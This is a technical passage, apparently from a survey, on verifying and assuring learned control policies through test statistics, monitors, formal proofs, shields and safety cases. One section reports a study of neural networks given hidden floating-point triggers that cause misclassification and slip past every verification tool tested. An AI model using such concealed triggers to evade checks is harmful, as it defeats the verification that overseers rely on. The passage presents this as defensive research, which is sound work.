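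Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, give an example in which the car stays the same but the season changes. With 90 percent confidence that summer is no more dangerous than winter, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replace only about 120 summer ones. They leave software updates to future work. A retrained policy would need its own evidence for the comparison with the earlier policy, and *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* describes reusing data from earlier versions of learned components as likely to be infeasible.

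### More rigs and faster simulation

A hundred rigs could complete 30,000 hours of testing in under two weeks, so a large manufacturer could use parallel testing to demonstrate a failure rate of one in 10,000 hours. Demonstrating a rate of one in a billion hours would still take 10,000 rigs 34 years. Each rig's own valves and injectors add useful variety, but if all the rigs run the same engine model, they also share its errors.

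Simulation without hardware scales much better. The Aachen engine simulation runs at 7.5 times real time, so 100 computers could simulate 30,000 hours in 40. The result is a claim about the simulation, however, and to carry it over to the real control unit, engineers have to run some of the same drives on the rig and compare. A drive can fail on the rig either because it fails in both places or because the simulation missed the failure:

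P(fails on rig) ≤ P(fails in simulation) + P(passes in simulation, fails on rig)

A million clean simulated drives would limit the first term to 3 in a million. If engineers check 378 varied drives on the rig and find no missed failure, the second term could still be as high as 0.8 percent. It then dominates the sum, and more simulation cannot reduce it. To claim a lower failure rate, engineers need a reason to believe that the simulation and the rig also agree on drives they have not compared, such as an understanding of which delays and valve effects the simulation omits. They cannot assume this agreement, because the policy that cut soot in simulation raised it by 30 percent on the rig.

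### Modest targets behind a monitor

Littlewood and Strigini suggest designing the surrounding system so that complex software doesn't need an extremely low failure rate. They cite British nuclear industry guidelines under which nobody could assume that safety-critical software failed less than once in 10,000 demands. Designers who needed higher reliability had to add separate safety mechanisms.

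With a run-time monitor, the rate of dangerous commands reaching the machine is

rate of dangerous commands × probability that the monitor misses one

Suppose tests show that the policy issues a dangerous command at most once in 1,000 hours and that the monitor misses at most one in 10,000 of these commands. Multiplying the two rates gives at most one missed dangerous command in 10 million hours. Demonstrating that rate directly would take about 3,400 years on one rig. Demonstrating the two rates separately takes 3,000 hours without a dangerous command from the policy and 30,000 dangerous commands that the monitor catches without a miss. If engineers can inject a dangerous command every ten seconds, the monitor test takes 83 hours.

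The calculation is valid only if the injected commands resemble those the policy issues, in the situations where it issues them. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which 27 separately written versions of a program processed a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini attribute this to some inputs being hard for everyone. Cold-engine conditions could fall outside both the policy's training and the monitor's map of safe limits, so the monitor would be least reliable when the policy needed correcting.

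Developers also have to record whether each monitor failure was a missed danger or a false alarm. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) shows that an assessor who has only the total number of failures can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when trying to be cautious. False alarms are hard to identify because an intervention changes what happens next, so a safe outcome doesn't show that the intervention was necessary. On a HIL rig, engineers can check by repeating the run with the monitor off, which would be reckless on a real engine.

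### Searching for failures

Random tests spend most of their time on conditions the policy handles easily. Falsification uses optimisation to look for a counterexample instead. Engineers first turn the requirement into a margin. For the Aachen limit on pressure rise, it would be

margin = 5 bar per degree − highest rise in the run

The search program changes the drive, reruns the simulation and keeps changes that shrink the margin. A negative margin is a failure. *Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Akazaki, Liu and colleagues, 2018) used RL for the search itself, to reduce the number of simulation runs. Adaptive stress testing also trains a searcher by RL, but rewards it for finding failures that are likely to occur, which steers it away from implausible combinations of disturbances.

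Unlike those two methods, importance sampling estimates how often failures happen. Engineers test rare, difficult conditions more often than they occur and then correct for the excess. Suppose one launch in 1,000 takes place in extreme cold. If 500 simulated cold launches produce 10 stalls, the stall probability in the cold is 2 percent, and cold launches contribute 0.02 × 0.001, or one stall in 50,000 launches overall. Random testing would take about 50,000 launches to produce one such stall. But the estimate depends on the accuracy of the one-in-1,000 figure, and it omits any failure outside the conditions that engineers thought to emphasise.

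In *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026) measured how many tests different methods need to find a first failure. They trained policies for four simulated tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft, driving an underpowered car up a hill and making a humanoid walk. Each test began from a different starting state. They kept only policies that failed at least once but fewer than 500 times in 100,000 random tests. Their method spreads its tests evenly but begins with the states a person would expect to be hardest, such as a cart that is already moving fast. The table gives averages over 20 repetitions.

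| | Pole | Spacecraft | Car | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures per 100,000 random tests | 226 | 164 | 56 | 112 |
| Tests to first failure, random | 492 | 533 | 2,177 | 1,261 |
| Tests to first failure, hardest states first | 63 | 70 | 444 | 525 |
| Tests to first failure, MDPFuzz | 2,341 | 616 | 96 | 1,268 |
| Tests to first failure, G-Model | 658 | 836 | over 96,000 | 4,008 |

Human insight into the task cut the number of tests by more than half in every case. MDPFuzz, which searches for low rewards, did worse than random testing on the pole task. Every successful run of that task earns the same reward, so the reward doesn't show which runs nearly failed. On the car task, where slower success earns less, MDPFuzz needed the fewest tests.

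In 19 of 20 repetitions on the car, G-Model ran 100,000 tests and found no failures, although random testing found 56 in the same number of tests. A developer who applied the 3/T formula to one of those 19 searches would have claimed at most 3 failures per 100,000 tests, about a nineteenth of the rate in random testing. The formula doesn't apply because G-Model didn't draw its tests at random from the conditions of use. A search that finds no failures may have missed them by testing the wrong conditions, but a single failure is enough to disprove a claim that the policy never fails. *Part-X* (2021) presents a family of search algorithms with probabilistic guarantees, intended to make searches that find no failures more informative.

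Searching for failures is also useful when hardware makes testing slow. *DreamTest* (2026) trains a model to predict which test conditions will make a policy fail, then uses its limited simulator runs on the most promising ones. A team could use the same approach to choose which drives to run on a HIL rig.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction puts a statistical limit on a prediction's error without assuming that errors follow a particular distribution, such as a bell curve. Suppose a model predicts an aircraft's speed one step ahead, and engineers record its error in 99 calibration cases. They sort the errors and take the 95th smallest as the limit. If the next case comes from the same conditions, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it stays within the limit with a probability of at least 95 percent. This requires exchangeability, meaning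 that swapping the new case with any calibration case would not change the probabilities.

*Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (Beirami and Islam, 2026) builds such a limit into a monitor for an RL policy that sets the throttle of a simulated F-16. The monitor predicts the airspeed six steps ahead, adds the error margin and, if possible, picks a throttle setting that keeps even the worst case within the required band. In the hardest scenario, with altered aerodynamics, noise, delays and a sudden change of target speed, the policy met the requirement in 60 percent of runs without the monitor and 95 percent with it.

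This is a useful improvement, but it is weak support for a guarantee. Beirami and Islam calibrated the margin in normal conditions, so the hardest scenario violated the exchangeability assumption. A more robust version widens the margin to allow for changed conditions, but engineers must know how large the change can be. The monitor also alters the throttle commands, which makes the aircraft behave differently from the flights recorded for calibration. Even in normal conditions, the chosen setting allows the error to exceed the margin in up to 30 percent of single-step predictions. Each scenario had only 20 runs, so 19 successes are compatible with a true failure rate of more than 20 percent.

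For rare failures, conformal prediction is limited by the same shortage of data as the 3/T bound. To set a limit that a new run will exceed with a probability of at most one in 10,000, engineers need at least 9,999 calibration runs, all exchangeable with the new run.

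## Mathematical proofs and the assumptions they rest on

A formal guarantee covers every state in a set, including states that no test visited. Test results cover only the runs that engineers carried out, and statistics can extend them only to a probability for similar runs. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) contrasts such proofs with falsification, which proves nothing if it finds no counterexample. But a proof is about a mathematical description of the controller and the plant, so it applies to the real machine only if that description is accurate.

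### A limit that holds for any network

A small example of residual RL shows how such a proof works. Let x(k) be the deviation of some quantity, such as a pressure, from its target at step k, and suppose

x(k+1) = a x(k) + u(k) + w(k)

The factor a describes the plant together with its conventional controller. With a = 0.8, a fifth of any deviation disappears at each step. The policy adds the correction u, which a limiter keeps between −0.1 and 0.1, and w is a disturbance of at most 0.05 in either direction. In the worst case, the correction and the disturbance both push the state away from the target:

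|x(k+1)| ≤ 0.8 |x(k)| + 0.15

The two effects balance at a deviation of 0.15/(1 − 0.8) = 0.75, since 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.15 = 0.75. Larger deviations shrink towards this value and smaller ones cannot grow past it. A deviation that starts at 2 is at most 0.89 after ten steps and at most 0.77 after twenty.

The calculation doesn't use the network's weights, so it would hold for an untrained policy, or one with corrupted memory, as long as the limiter works. For the same reason, it provides no evidence that the policy improves control. Without the learned correction the limit would be 0.25, so including the policy is justified only if it performs better in normal operation.

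The result does depend on a, which engineers have to measure or calculate from a plant model.

| Real value of a | Limit on the deviation |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 1.5 |
| 0.95 | 3 |
| 1 | None |

If the real value is 0.9, the limit doubles to 1.5. The algebra is still correct, so rechecking the proof would not reveal the problem.

### Bounds on a network's output

A limiter is enough to bound the size of a correction, but other claims depend on what the network computes. For example, the simplified satellite network has two inputs and scores a 200-millisecond coil pulse as 0.52x₁ + 0.31x₂ and a 500-millisecond pulse as 0.47x₁ + 0.38x₂. Engineers might want to prove that it chooses the 200-millisecond pulse whenever x₁ is between 0.8 and 0.9 and x₂ is between 0.4 and 0.5.

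The simplest method calculates a range for each score separately. The short pulse scores between 0.540 and 0.623, and the long one between 0.528 and 0.613. These ranges overlap, so the method fails to prove the claim. But it doesn't account for both scores using the same inputs. The short pulse's score minus the long one's is 0.05x₁ − 0.07x₂, which lies between 0.005 and 0.017. This difference is always positive, so the network chooses the short pulse for every input pair in the range.

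Verification programs track such dependencies through each layer of a network. They usually have to simplify, which makes the calculated range wider than the true one. A program can therefore fail to prove a true claim.

A faster method uses a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how much the output can change for a given change in the input. If the highest score leads every other by more than L × ε, no input change smaller than ε can alter the choice. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, describes a program that makes this check in milliseconds and applies it to all 500,000 test cases in one data set. His networks classify images and other data, but the same check could show that a small sensor error won't change a controller's choice of action. The check covers only a single decision, but each of a controller's actions also changes the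 states it will face next.

### Reachability analysis of the closed loop

Reachability analysis follows the controller and the plant together. In its forward form, it starts with the set of all possible initial states and bounds the actions the controller could choose there. It then applies the plant model with every such action and disturbance to get a set containing all possible next states. The analysis repeats this process and checks whether any set contains an unsafe state. If a new set lies inside the previous one, the system can never leave that earlier set, and the guarantee holds for unlimited time.

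The sets need simple shapes, such as boxes, to keep the calculation manageable. Each box includes some states that the system cannot reach, and these errors accumulate. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) describes a learned controller for a simulated car that had no unsafe run in 1,000 trials. By the 3/T rule, that limits its failure probability to about 0.3 percent per run, but reachability analysis found a possible violation after three steps. The program changed the controller's action in 39 small regions of its input space, and the analysis then succeeded. The researchers could not tell whether the original violation was a rare real failure or a result of the overestimate.

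The analysis can also start from the failure and work backwards. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) calculates, for each state, how close the worst possible sensor errors could bring the system to failure. In one example, an aircraft taxis at 5 metres per second while a neural network estimates its position and heading from camera images. The system fails if the aircraft strays 10 metres from the centreline.

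The team set the limits on the network's errors using a sample of simulated test images. With limits wide enough to contain 99.68 percent of the errors on those images, they could prove that the aircraft stayed on the runway for 20 seconds. With limits that contained 99.7 percent, the controller was safe only with different settings of its two gains. The guarantee covers every combination of errors within the limits, but not errors outside them. If the network made one estimate a second and performed as it did on the test images, an error would fall outside the 99.68 percent limits about every five minutes.

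Their second example, a rover driving in the dark, allows a direct comparison between proof and testing. For a conventional controller, the team simulated 10,000 runs from each state on a grid, with random position errors. The results had settled after a tenth of the runs, but the simulations still missed many states that the proof identified as unsafe. Random errors tend to cancel out, whereas the proof covers the case where every error pushes the rover towards an obstacle. That case may be extremely unlikely, so the proof is most relevant where an error can persist, as with a miscalibrated sensor.

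Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026), in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, combine the two directions by running most steps forward from the initial states and the last few backward from the unsafe ones. They then check that the two sets of states don't overlap. For the largest of three networks controlling a simulated car, this cut the time to prove that the car avoids unsafe states from 49 minutes to 7. The table shows the size of problem that recent methods handled, though they were run on different computers.

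| System | State variables | Period covered | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control (Kresse and colleagues) | 2 | Unlimited | 19 seconds, with repairs |
| Taxiing aircraft (Lin, Pinto and Bansal) | 3 | 20 seconds | 2 seconds |
| Rover with a neural network (Lin, Pinto and Bansal) | 3 | 5 seconds | 30 minutes |
| Car (Akinwande and colleagues) | 4 | 50 steps | 4 to 7 minutes |
| Aircraft orientation (Akinwande and colleagues) | 6 | 10 steps | About an hour |

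The EGR policy has thirteen inputs, and a full engine model would add internal states. Ten of the policy's decisions cover two seconds of driving. Directly proving that the policy never stalls the engine during a 30-minute drive is therefore a far larger problem than the examples in the table.

### Lyapunov and barrier functions

Engineers can avoid following the system step by step if they find a Lyapunov function, which measures how far the system's state is from rest, somewhat like energy. If this function falls wherever the state is outside a region around the target, the system must move towards that region. In the small example, |x| is a Lyapunov function because it falls whenever it is above 0.75.

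A barrier function instead separates safe states from unsafe ones. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, give three conditions for such a function. It must be zero or positive at every initial state, it must be negative at every unsafe state, and the system must never be able to take it from positive to negative. Suppose the system in the example starts with a deviation of at most 1, and anything larger is unsafe. The function 1 − |x| meets all three conditions when a is 0.8, because a deviation of 1 leads to at most 0.95 at the next step. When a is 0.9, a deviation of 1 can lead to 1.05, so the third condition fails.

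Both methods can cover unlimited time, but someone has to find the function and prove that its conditions hold everywhere. For complicated systems, researchers often train a neural network to serve as the function, which a verification program then has to check too. The simplest check uses a grid of states. With 100 points for each state variable, three variables need a million points and thirteen need 10²⁶. Henzinger and colleagues propose checking the conditions during operation instead, only for the states that the system could soon reach.

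### The powertrain study and its bench test

In *Sim-to-Real Powertrain Vibration Control via Model-Based Assisted Domain-Randomized Reinforcement Learning*, Yonezawa, Yonezawa and Kajiwara combined a Lyapunov proof with tests on real hardware. A sudden change in engine torque makes a car's shafts twist and vibrate. Backlash, the play between gear teeth, makes this worse because the teeth separate and then collide. The researchers designed a conventional controller from a linear model that omits backlash, then added a correction from a policy with two hidden layers of 64 units.

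The policy was trained in simulation. Each training run used random values for two masses, three damping coefficients and the amount of play, all within 50 percent of nominal. The policy learned to correct for differences that the conventional controller's model left out.

The proof treats those differences as an extra disturbance Δ:

dX/dt = A X + B₁w + B₂u + B₃Δ

Here X is the combined state of the powertrain and the conventional controller, w contains the target signal and outside disturbances, and u is the learned correction. The matrices come from the nominal model. Because the conventional controller stabilises that model, the researchers can construct an energy-like function V that satisfies

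dV/dt ≤ −s‖X‖² + 2b‖X‖

where ‖X‖ is the size of the state and s is a positive constant. The number b adds up the largest possible effects of w, u and Δ. V therefore falls whenever ‖X‖ exceeds 2b/s, and the state ends within

‖X‖ ≤ √κ × 2b/s

The factor √κ accounts for the shape of V, whose contours are ellipses instead of circles. The bound depends on the policy only through its saturation level, which is the largest correction it can make. The designers can tighten the bound by lowering that level, but this gives the policy less influence.

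Yonezawa and colleagues conclude that the policy cannot destabilise the system, which follows if the mismatch Δ has a fixed limit. They support this assumption by arguing that the backlash force is limited and that the parameters stay within the training ranges. But a wrong mass or damping coefficient causes a mismatch that grows with the motion, so Δ can have a fixed limit only while the motion stays within some region. The proof relies on that limit to show that the motion stays within the region.

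In the small example, if a is really 0.9, the model with 0.8 leaves out a term of 0.1x. An engineer who expected x to stay within 0.75 would allow 0.075 for this term, which raises the limit to (0.15 + 0.075)/0.2 = 1.125. At that deviation the missing term can reach 0.1125, so the allowance was too small. The assumed and calculated limits agree only at 1.5, where the allowance is 0.15 and the limit is (0.15 + 0.15)/0.2. For the powertrain, engineers would have to show in the same way that the final bound lies inside the region where the limit on Δ holds. The study gives no numerical value for the bound or for the limit on Δ, so readers cannot check this.

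The bench tests used three connected masses with an adjustable gap, driven by a linear motor. An embedded signal processor ran the policy and the conventional controller every 6 milliseconds, without further training. The researchers tested five policies from separate training runs. The table gives the average tracking error, which combines the deviations over a whole run.

| Controller | 5 mm of play | 7.5 mm of play |
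|---|---|---|
| None | 0.739 | 1.119 |
| Policy alone | 0.400 | 0.546 |
| Conventional controller alone | 0.263 | 0.369 |
| Conventional controller with policy | 0.234 | 0.361 |

The combination had the smallest error in both cases, 11 percent below the conventional controller in the first and 2 percent below it in the second. The five policies differed little, with standard deviations of 0.002 and 0.004. The 2 percent advantage is hard to judge because the study reports no spread for repeated runs of the conventional controller. Shortly after the torque changed direction, the policy opposed the conventional controller's command and softened the collision across the gap.

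In simulation, the policy was most useful when the plant differed strongly from the nominal model. With the parameters and target levels at the extremes of their ranges, it reduced the average error from 1.67 to 1.09. On the nominal model, the error was 0.59 with the conventional controller alone and 0.80 with the policy added.

These experiments are good evidence that the policies work on hardware, but they do not test the assumptions behind the bound. The researchers did not measure Δ on the bench or compare the largest motion with a predicted limit. The combination also suppressed overshoot less well than in simulation, which they say may be due to motor friction and nonlinear springs. Both effects belong in Δ, but their argument for a limit on Δ mentions neither. The proof also assumes that the controller acts continuously, whereas the processor updated its command every 6 milliseconds.

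### Shields and safety nets

Limiting the size of every correction is crude, because an action that is harmless in one state may be dangerous in another. A shield calculates which actions are safe in the current state and replaces any other action, usually with the closest safe one. This kind of shield relies on a proof about a plant model, whereas the Aachen engine monitor relied on a map of measured limits.

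Stolz, Lüntzel and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency*, built one for a simulated vehicle that has to reach a goal among ten obstacles. For each obstacle, the shield calculates

margin = distance to obstacle − m v² / (2F)

where m is the vehicle's mass, v its speed towards the obstacle and F its maximum braking force. The last term is the braking distance. The shield permits only those actions that keep every margin from becoming negative, and it also limits how quickly a margin may shrink.

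A shield of this kind must have a safe action available in every state it allows. A rule that only prevented a collision at the next step would not meet this requirement, because it could let the vehicle approach an obstacle too fast to stop. The shield avoids this by using the braking distance to act while the vehicle can still stop.

Another approach corrects the network before deployment. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, studied networks that compress the large tables behind an aircraft collision-avoidance system. The tables list the best advisory for each combination of positions, speeds and other inputs. The researchers ran their networks on every entry and stored the cases in which a network was wrong. In operation, the combined program, which they call a safety net, checks these exceptions first and uses the network only for cases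 not listed.

For horizontal manoeuvres, the networks gave the right advisory in 99.65 percent of cases, and the complete system took up 4.8 megabytes. For vertical manoeuvres, they were right in 97.77 percent of cases, but the exceptions alone took up 221 megabytes. Both would fit in a flight computer with 512 megabytes of memory, while even a reduced version of the original table needs at least 4 gigabytes.

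The combined system agrees with the table at every listed point, so the claim does not depend on how well the networks learned. Between points, the system rounds the measured state to the nearest listed point, whereas the original table-based systems interpolate. An earlier version of the method proved agreement over continuous regions, and Christensen and colleagues leave extending their guarantee to such regions for future work. Their tables are also simplified. One part of the horizontal table has 53,792 points, compared with about 1.2 billion for a comparable part of the full system.

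This method requires a correct answer for every case, which the collision-avoidance table provides. An RL policy trained on an engine has no such table, and the EGR policy's thirteen inputs have too many combinations to list.

### A simple backup controller

In the Simplex design, which Nesti and colleagues used for their pendulum and rover, the monitor does not correct individual actions but hands control to the backup controller before the plant leaves a safe region. Engineers then don't have to prove anything about the network's choices, but they do have to prove the following:

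- From every state in the region, the backup controller can keep the plant safe.
- The monitor switches early enough, even if the network chooses the worst possible command until then.
- The monitor and the backup controller meet their deadlines on the real processor, and the network cannot delay or overwrite them.

The second requirement is easy to underestimate, because the monitor observes the plant only at intervals and needs time to calculate. Henzinger and colleagues derive a condition for monitors that look ahead. If the monitor observes the plant every ε seconds and the backup needs h seconds to bring the plant to safety, the monitor has to check the next h + 2ε seconds and finish within ε seconds. One of the two extra intervals covers the time for the check, and the other covers the wait until the next result.

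A car travelling at 20 metres per second, with brakes that can slow it by 8 metres per second squared, needs 2.5 seconds and 25 metres to stop. If a monitor runs every 0.1 seconds, each check has to cover the next 2.7 seconds. The car travels another 4 metres in the extra 0.2 seconds, so a monitor that switched only when 25 metres remained would be too late, even though its braking calculation was correct.

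The first requirement also restricts where engineers can use the design. A satellite that can tumble safely needs almost no backup, and a rover's backup can simply stop it. But an aircraft needs a backup controller that can keep it flying from every state in which the monitor might hand over control.

### When the machine changes

A shield or backup controller can become unsafe without any change in its software. Suppose Stolz and colleagues' vehicle has a mass of 1 and a braking force of 2, and approaches an obstacle at a speed of 2. It needs a distance of 1 to stop. If worn brakes halve the braking force, it needs a distance of 2, but the shield still lets it approach at full speed until it is 1 from the obstacle. It would then hit the obstacle at a speed of about 1.4.

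The researchers tested this in simulation. They trained five policies with the original values, then varied the mass, braking force and acceleration force and ran each policy 100 times per setting. With the old shield, collisions occurred mainly when the brakes were weak or the vehicle was heavy. After the researchers updated the shield with the new values, there were no collisions at any setting. The updated shield intervened more often when braking was weak, because the vehicle had to keep a greater distance. Retraining the policies made little difference in many settings.

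The result supports basing the safety claim on the shield, since the team restored safety without changing the network. But the simulation supplied the exact new mass and braking force. In a real car, someone would have to measure the worn brakes or estimate their force during driving, and too high an estimate would cause the same failure. Engineers could instead design the shield for the weakest brakes they expect, but Stolz and colleagues point out that such allowances have to stay small, or the controller becomes too cautious to be useful.

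### Missing delays and missing properties

A plant model can contain the right masses and forces but leave out a delay. Suppose the plant in the small example doubles any deviation at each step when left alone, and the conventional controller subtracts 1.2 times the measured deviation. Together they leave a factor of 0.8, as before. If the measurement arrives one step late, the equation without disturbances becomes

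x(k+1) = 2x(k) − 1.2x(k−1)

With the delay included, a state that starts from a steady deviation of 1 swings to −2.0 after seven steps and to 3.9 after fourteen, and the swings continue to grow. The learned correction does not contribute to this growth, so limiting it would not help. A proof that omits the delay would guarantee stability even though the system with the delay is unstable.

A proof can also omit an important requirement even when it is correct and its model is accurate. Engineers can write properties in temporal logic, a notation for statements such as "the pressure rise always stays below 5 bar per degree", which makes the properties unambiguous but doesn't reveal whether any are missing. A policy for the Aachen engine could satisfy that property by never igniting the fuel, so engineers would need a second property about misfires, and perhaps a third about how quickly the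 load must follow its target. The taxiing proof shows that the aircraft stays on the runway, but not that it avoids another aircraft there.

### Rounding on the real chip

Most verification programs treat a network as a function of exact real numbers, while a processor rounds after nearly every operation. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, showed that this difference can defeat a proof completely. They added a small detector to a network that recognises handwritten digits. It calculates

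16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216

The exact answer is 1. 64-bit arithmetic also gives 1, but 32-bit arithmetic rounds away the added 1 and gives 0. The researchers used this difference as a hidden switch that makes the network choose the wrong digit. One version recognised 98.11 percent of the test digits in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11 percent in 32-bit arithmetic.

Other detectors responded to the order of additions. With one of them, the same software on the same graphics processor recognised 0.11 percent of the digits when it handled one image at a time and 98.11 percent when it handled ten at a time. The researchers then tested eight verification methods, in ten set-ups, on the altered networks. All ten missed the detector that responded to number format and the best hidden of the three that responded to the order of additions. The methods included β-CROWN, which belongs to the same family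 as the program that bounded the rover's network.

These networks were built as deliberate attacks, so they show that such failures are possible but not how often they happen by accident. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) describes rounding differences as large enough to invalidate many proofs. Murray found a smaller practical effect in ordinary networks. He searched for images that a mathematically correct program had certified as robust, but for which a small change still altered the network's answer. In 32-bit armithmetic, he found them only for changes of up to about two millionths. He found none at the sizes researchers normally test, between 0.14 and 0.3.

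Murray then changed one network by adding a million to each value in its last hidden layer and subtracting the effect afterwards. In exact arithmetic this makes almost no difference. On the processor, the large numbers caused much larger rounding errors. The network was still 98.33 percent accurate and the program still certified 9,549 of 10,000 images, but for 24 of them he found a nearby image that the network classified differently.

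Lower precision also makes the problem worse. In 16-bit arithmetic, Murray found false certificates for changes of up to 0.009. Converting a controller's weights to fewer bits can be worse, because it changes the network itself. When its weights are rounded to the nearest tenth, the simplified satellite network chooses the long pulse for every input in the range where the trained network provably chooses the short one.

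Engineers therefore have to verify the converted network in the number format it actually uses. Szász and colleagues consider this feasible if the processor always performs the same operations in the same order and the proof follows that order. A small embedded processor can meet this condition more easily than a graphics processor, as long as the compiler doesn't reorder the calculation. Murray's method requires a larger lead between scores to allow for rounding, and most of his networks lost few certificates as a result. The method covers only functions that the processor evaluates without rounding, which excludes the hyperbolic tangent at the output of the EGR policy. He checked the theory with Rocq, a program for verifying mathematical proofs, but the certifier is separate, unverified software.

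### Testing a proof's assumptions

Tests on a rig or bench can show whether the real system behaves as a proof assumes. In the small example, engineers can record the state and the correction at each step and calculate the part that the model doesn't explain:

remainder = x(k+1) − 0.8x(k) − u(k)

The proof assumes that this never exceeds 0.05 in either direction. One reliable measurement of 0.07 would refute the assumption, and engineers would have to correct the value of *a*, allow for larger disturbances, or look for a missing delay.

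They also have to test far from the target. If a is really 0.9, the missing term is 0.1x. At a deviation of 0.1 it is only 0.01, which normal disturbances can easily hide. At a deviation of 1.2 it is 0.12, so the remainder is at least 0.07 whatever the disturbance. A long test near the target could miss an error that a few large, deliberate deviations would reveal.

A HIL rig is well suited to testing assumptions about the control unit, such as its delays, its rounding and whether the limiter stops a correction above 0.1. It can also test valves or other actuators if the rig includes real ones. It cannot test the value of *a*, because the plant is simulated. Engineers need a test bench or measurements from the machine in service to check that value.

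Proofs can also make rig tests more efficient. With a bound like the one for the powertrain, engineers can concentrate on the limiter, the disturbances and the plant model instead of trying every output of the network. When a proof fails, some methods produce the sequence of errors that makes the system fail. Lin, Pinto and Bansal's method does this for controllers simple enough to analyse exactly. Engineers could replay such a sequence on a rig to see whether the real control unit also fails.

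Measurements can refute an assumption in this way, but they cannot establish it for all cases. If the remainder stays within 0.05 for 10,000 steps, and the steps are independent and typical of later use, its probability of exceeding 0.05 could still be 3 in 10,000 per step. At the EGR policy's rate of five decisions a second, that would mean an average of one violation every eleven minutes. Engineers can keep running the same check during operation and switch to a backup controller when the remainder grows too large, but the backup has to be safe on a plant that no longer matches the original model.

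## Assurance cases, safety standards and certification

A proof about a limiter, a timing analysis and a HIL campaign each support a different claim about a controller. Before a manufacturer sells a car that depends on the controller, developers have to show, in a form an outsider can check, that these claims together establish acceptable safety. They do this with an assurance case, which many engineers call a safety case.

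### Claims, arguments and evidence

In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) distinguish three parts of a safety case. A claim is a statement about the system that is either true or false. Evidence is a test result, analysis or other record that establishes a fact. The argument is the reasoning that leads from the evidence to the claim.

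For the UPMSat-2 satellite policy, the claim might be that the controller always chooses a command within 100 milliseconds. The evidence is that the longest path found by static analysis takes 73.9 milliseconds. The argument is that the analysis covered every path through the code, that its model of the processor is correct, and that no other task delays the network. Pérez-Muñoz and colleagues assumed this last condition without testing it, which a reviewer who saw only the two times could easily miss.

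Nobody can directly test a claim such as "the controller is acceptably safe in this car, on these roads, at these temperatures", so developers divide it into claims about particular hazards, and keep dividing until a test, measurement or proof can support each one. If the top claim needs all of these claims to hold, a missing analysis of cold starts leaves it unsupported, even if the valves pass a hundred tests.

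### AMLAS-RL and a simulated delivery vehicle

*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos et al., 2025) describes how to build an assurance case for a learned policy. The method, AMLAS-RL, adapts an earlier University of York framework for supervised learning called AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems). Each of the six stages of AMLAS-RL produces part of the argument and the evidence for it.

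The example is a simulated two-wheeled vehicle that carries goods to a destination. Eight unsafe zones and one obstacle lie at random positions. The policy receives 48 range readings and sets the speed of each wheel. The vehicle starts with 250 units of energy and uses one per time step.

1. **Safety scoping.** The team describes the system and its operating domain, analyses the hazards and sets safety requirements. The vehicle must reach its destination before the energy runs out in at least 60 percent of missions. It may spend no more than 20 steps in unsafe zones, and it may hit the obstacle in at most 10 percent of missions.
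2. **Requirements for the policy.** With an image classifier, engineers would have to translate a system requirement into permitted error rates. This policy has complete control of the vehicle, so the requirements carry over unchanged. The team flags the limits on unsafe zones and collisions because they can conflict with reaching the destination.
3. **Data management.** The simulator produces the training data, so the team has to justify the simulator instead of a fixed data set. It must reproduce the real dynamics, cover the operating domain and supply the same kind of inputs as the deployed sensors. The team also writes plans for training, internal tests and verification. An independent group writes the verification plan, which the developers may not see.
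4. **Model learning.** The developers choose a reward, train the policy and run their own tests. Here the reward paid for progress towards the destination and penalised unsafe zones and collisions.
5. **Verification.** The independent group carries out its plan, including tests in situations likely to cause trouble.
6. **Deployment.** Engineers test the policy inside the complete system and log the sequence of states that leads to each failure, because a single bad action may not explain it.

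Keeping the verification plan secret prevents the developers from tuning the policy to the final test. But the third stage was unrealistically easy. The vehicle exists only in the simulator, so Imrie and colleagues could treat the simulator as a perfect copy of it. For an engine, justifying the plant model would be one of the hardest parts of the assurance case.

The verification group ran 500 missions from random starting positions and 250 that began 0.2 to 0.3 metres from the obstacle. It also used 5,000 missions to build a simplified probability model, which it analysed with a model checker, a program that calculates whether a model has a stated property.

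| Measure | Requirement | Developers' tests | Random starts | Starts near obstacle | Model checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missions reaching the destination | At least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
| Average steps in unsafe zones | At most 20 | 15.94 | 15.51 | 23.48 | 17.52 |
| Missions ending in a collision | At most 10% | 7.56% | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |

The policy met all three requirements from random starts but missed two when it started near the obstacle. Imrie and colleagues conclude that the team should return to the third stage and revise its plans. They describe the deployment stage but did not carry it out.

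### How firm the results are

With 500 missions, the standard error of the 60.8 percent success rate is

√(0.608 × 0.392 / 500) ≈ 0.022

or about 2 percentage points. The policy passed by 0.8 points, so its true rate could easily be below 60 percent. At the same observed rate, the group would need about 10,000 missions before the lower end of a one-sided 95 percent confidence interval reached 60 percent. The miss near the obstacle is not firm either. With 250 missions the standard error is about 3 points, and a policy with a true rate of exactly 60 percent would score 57.6 or lower nearly one time in four.

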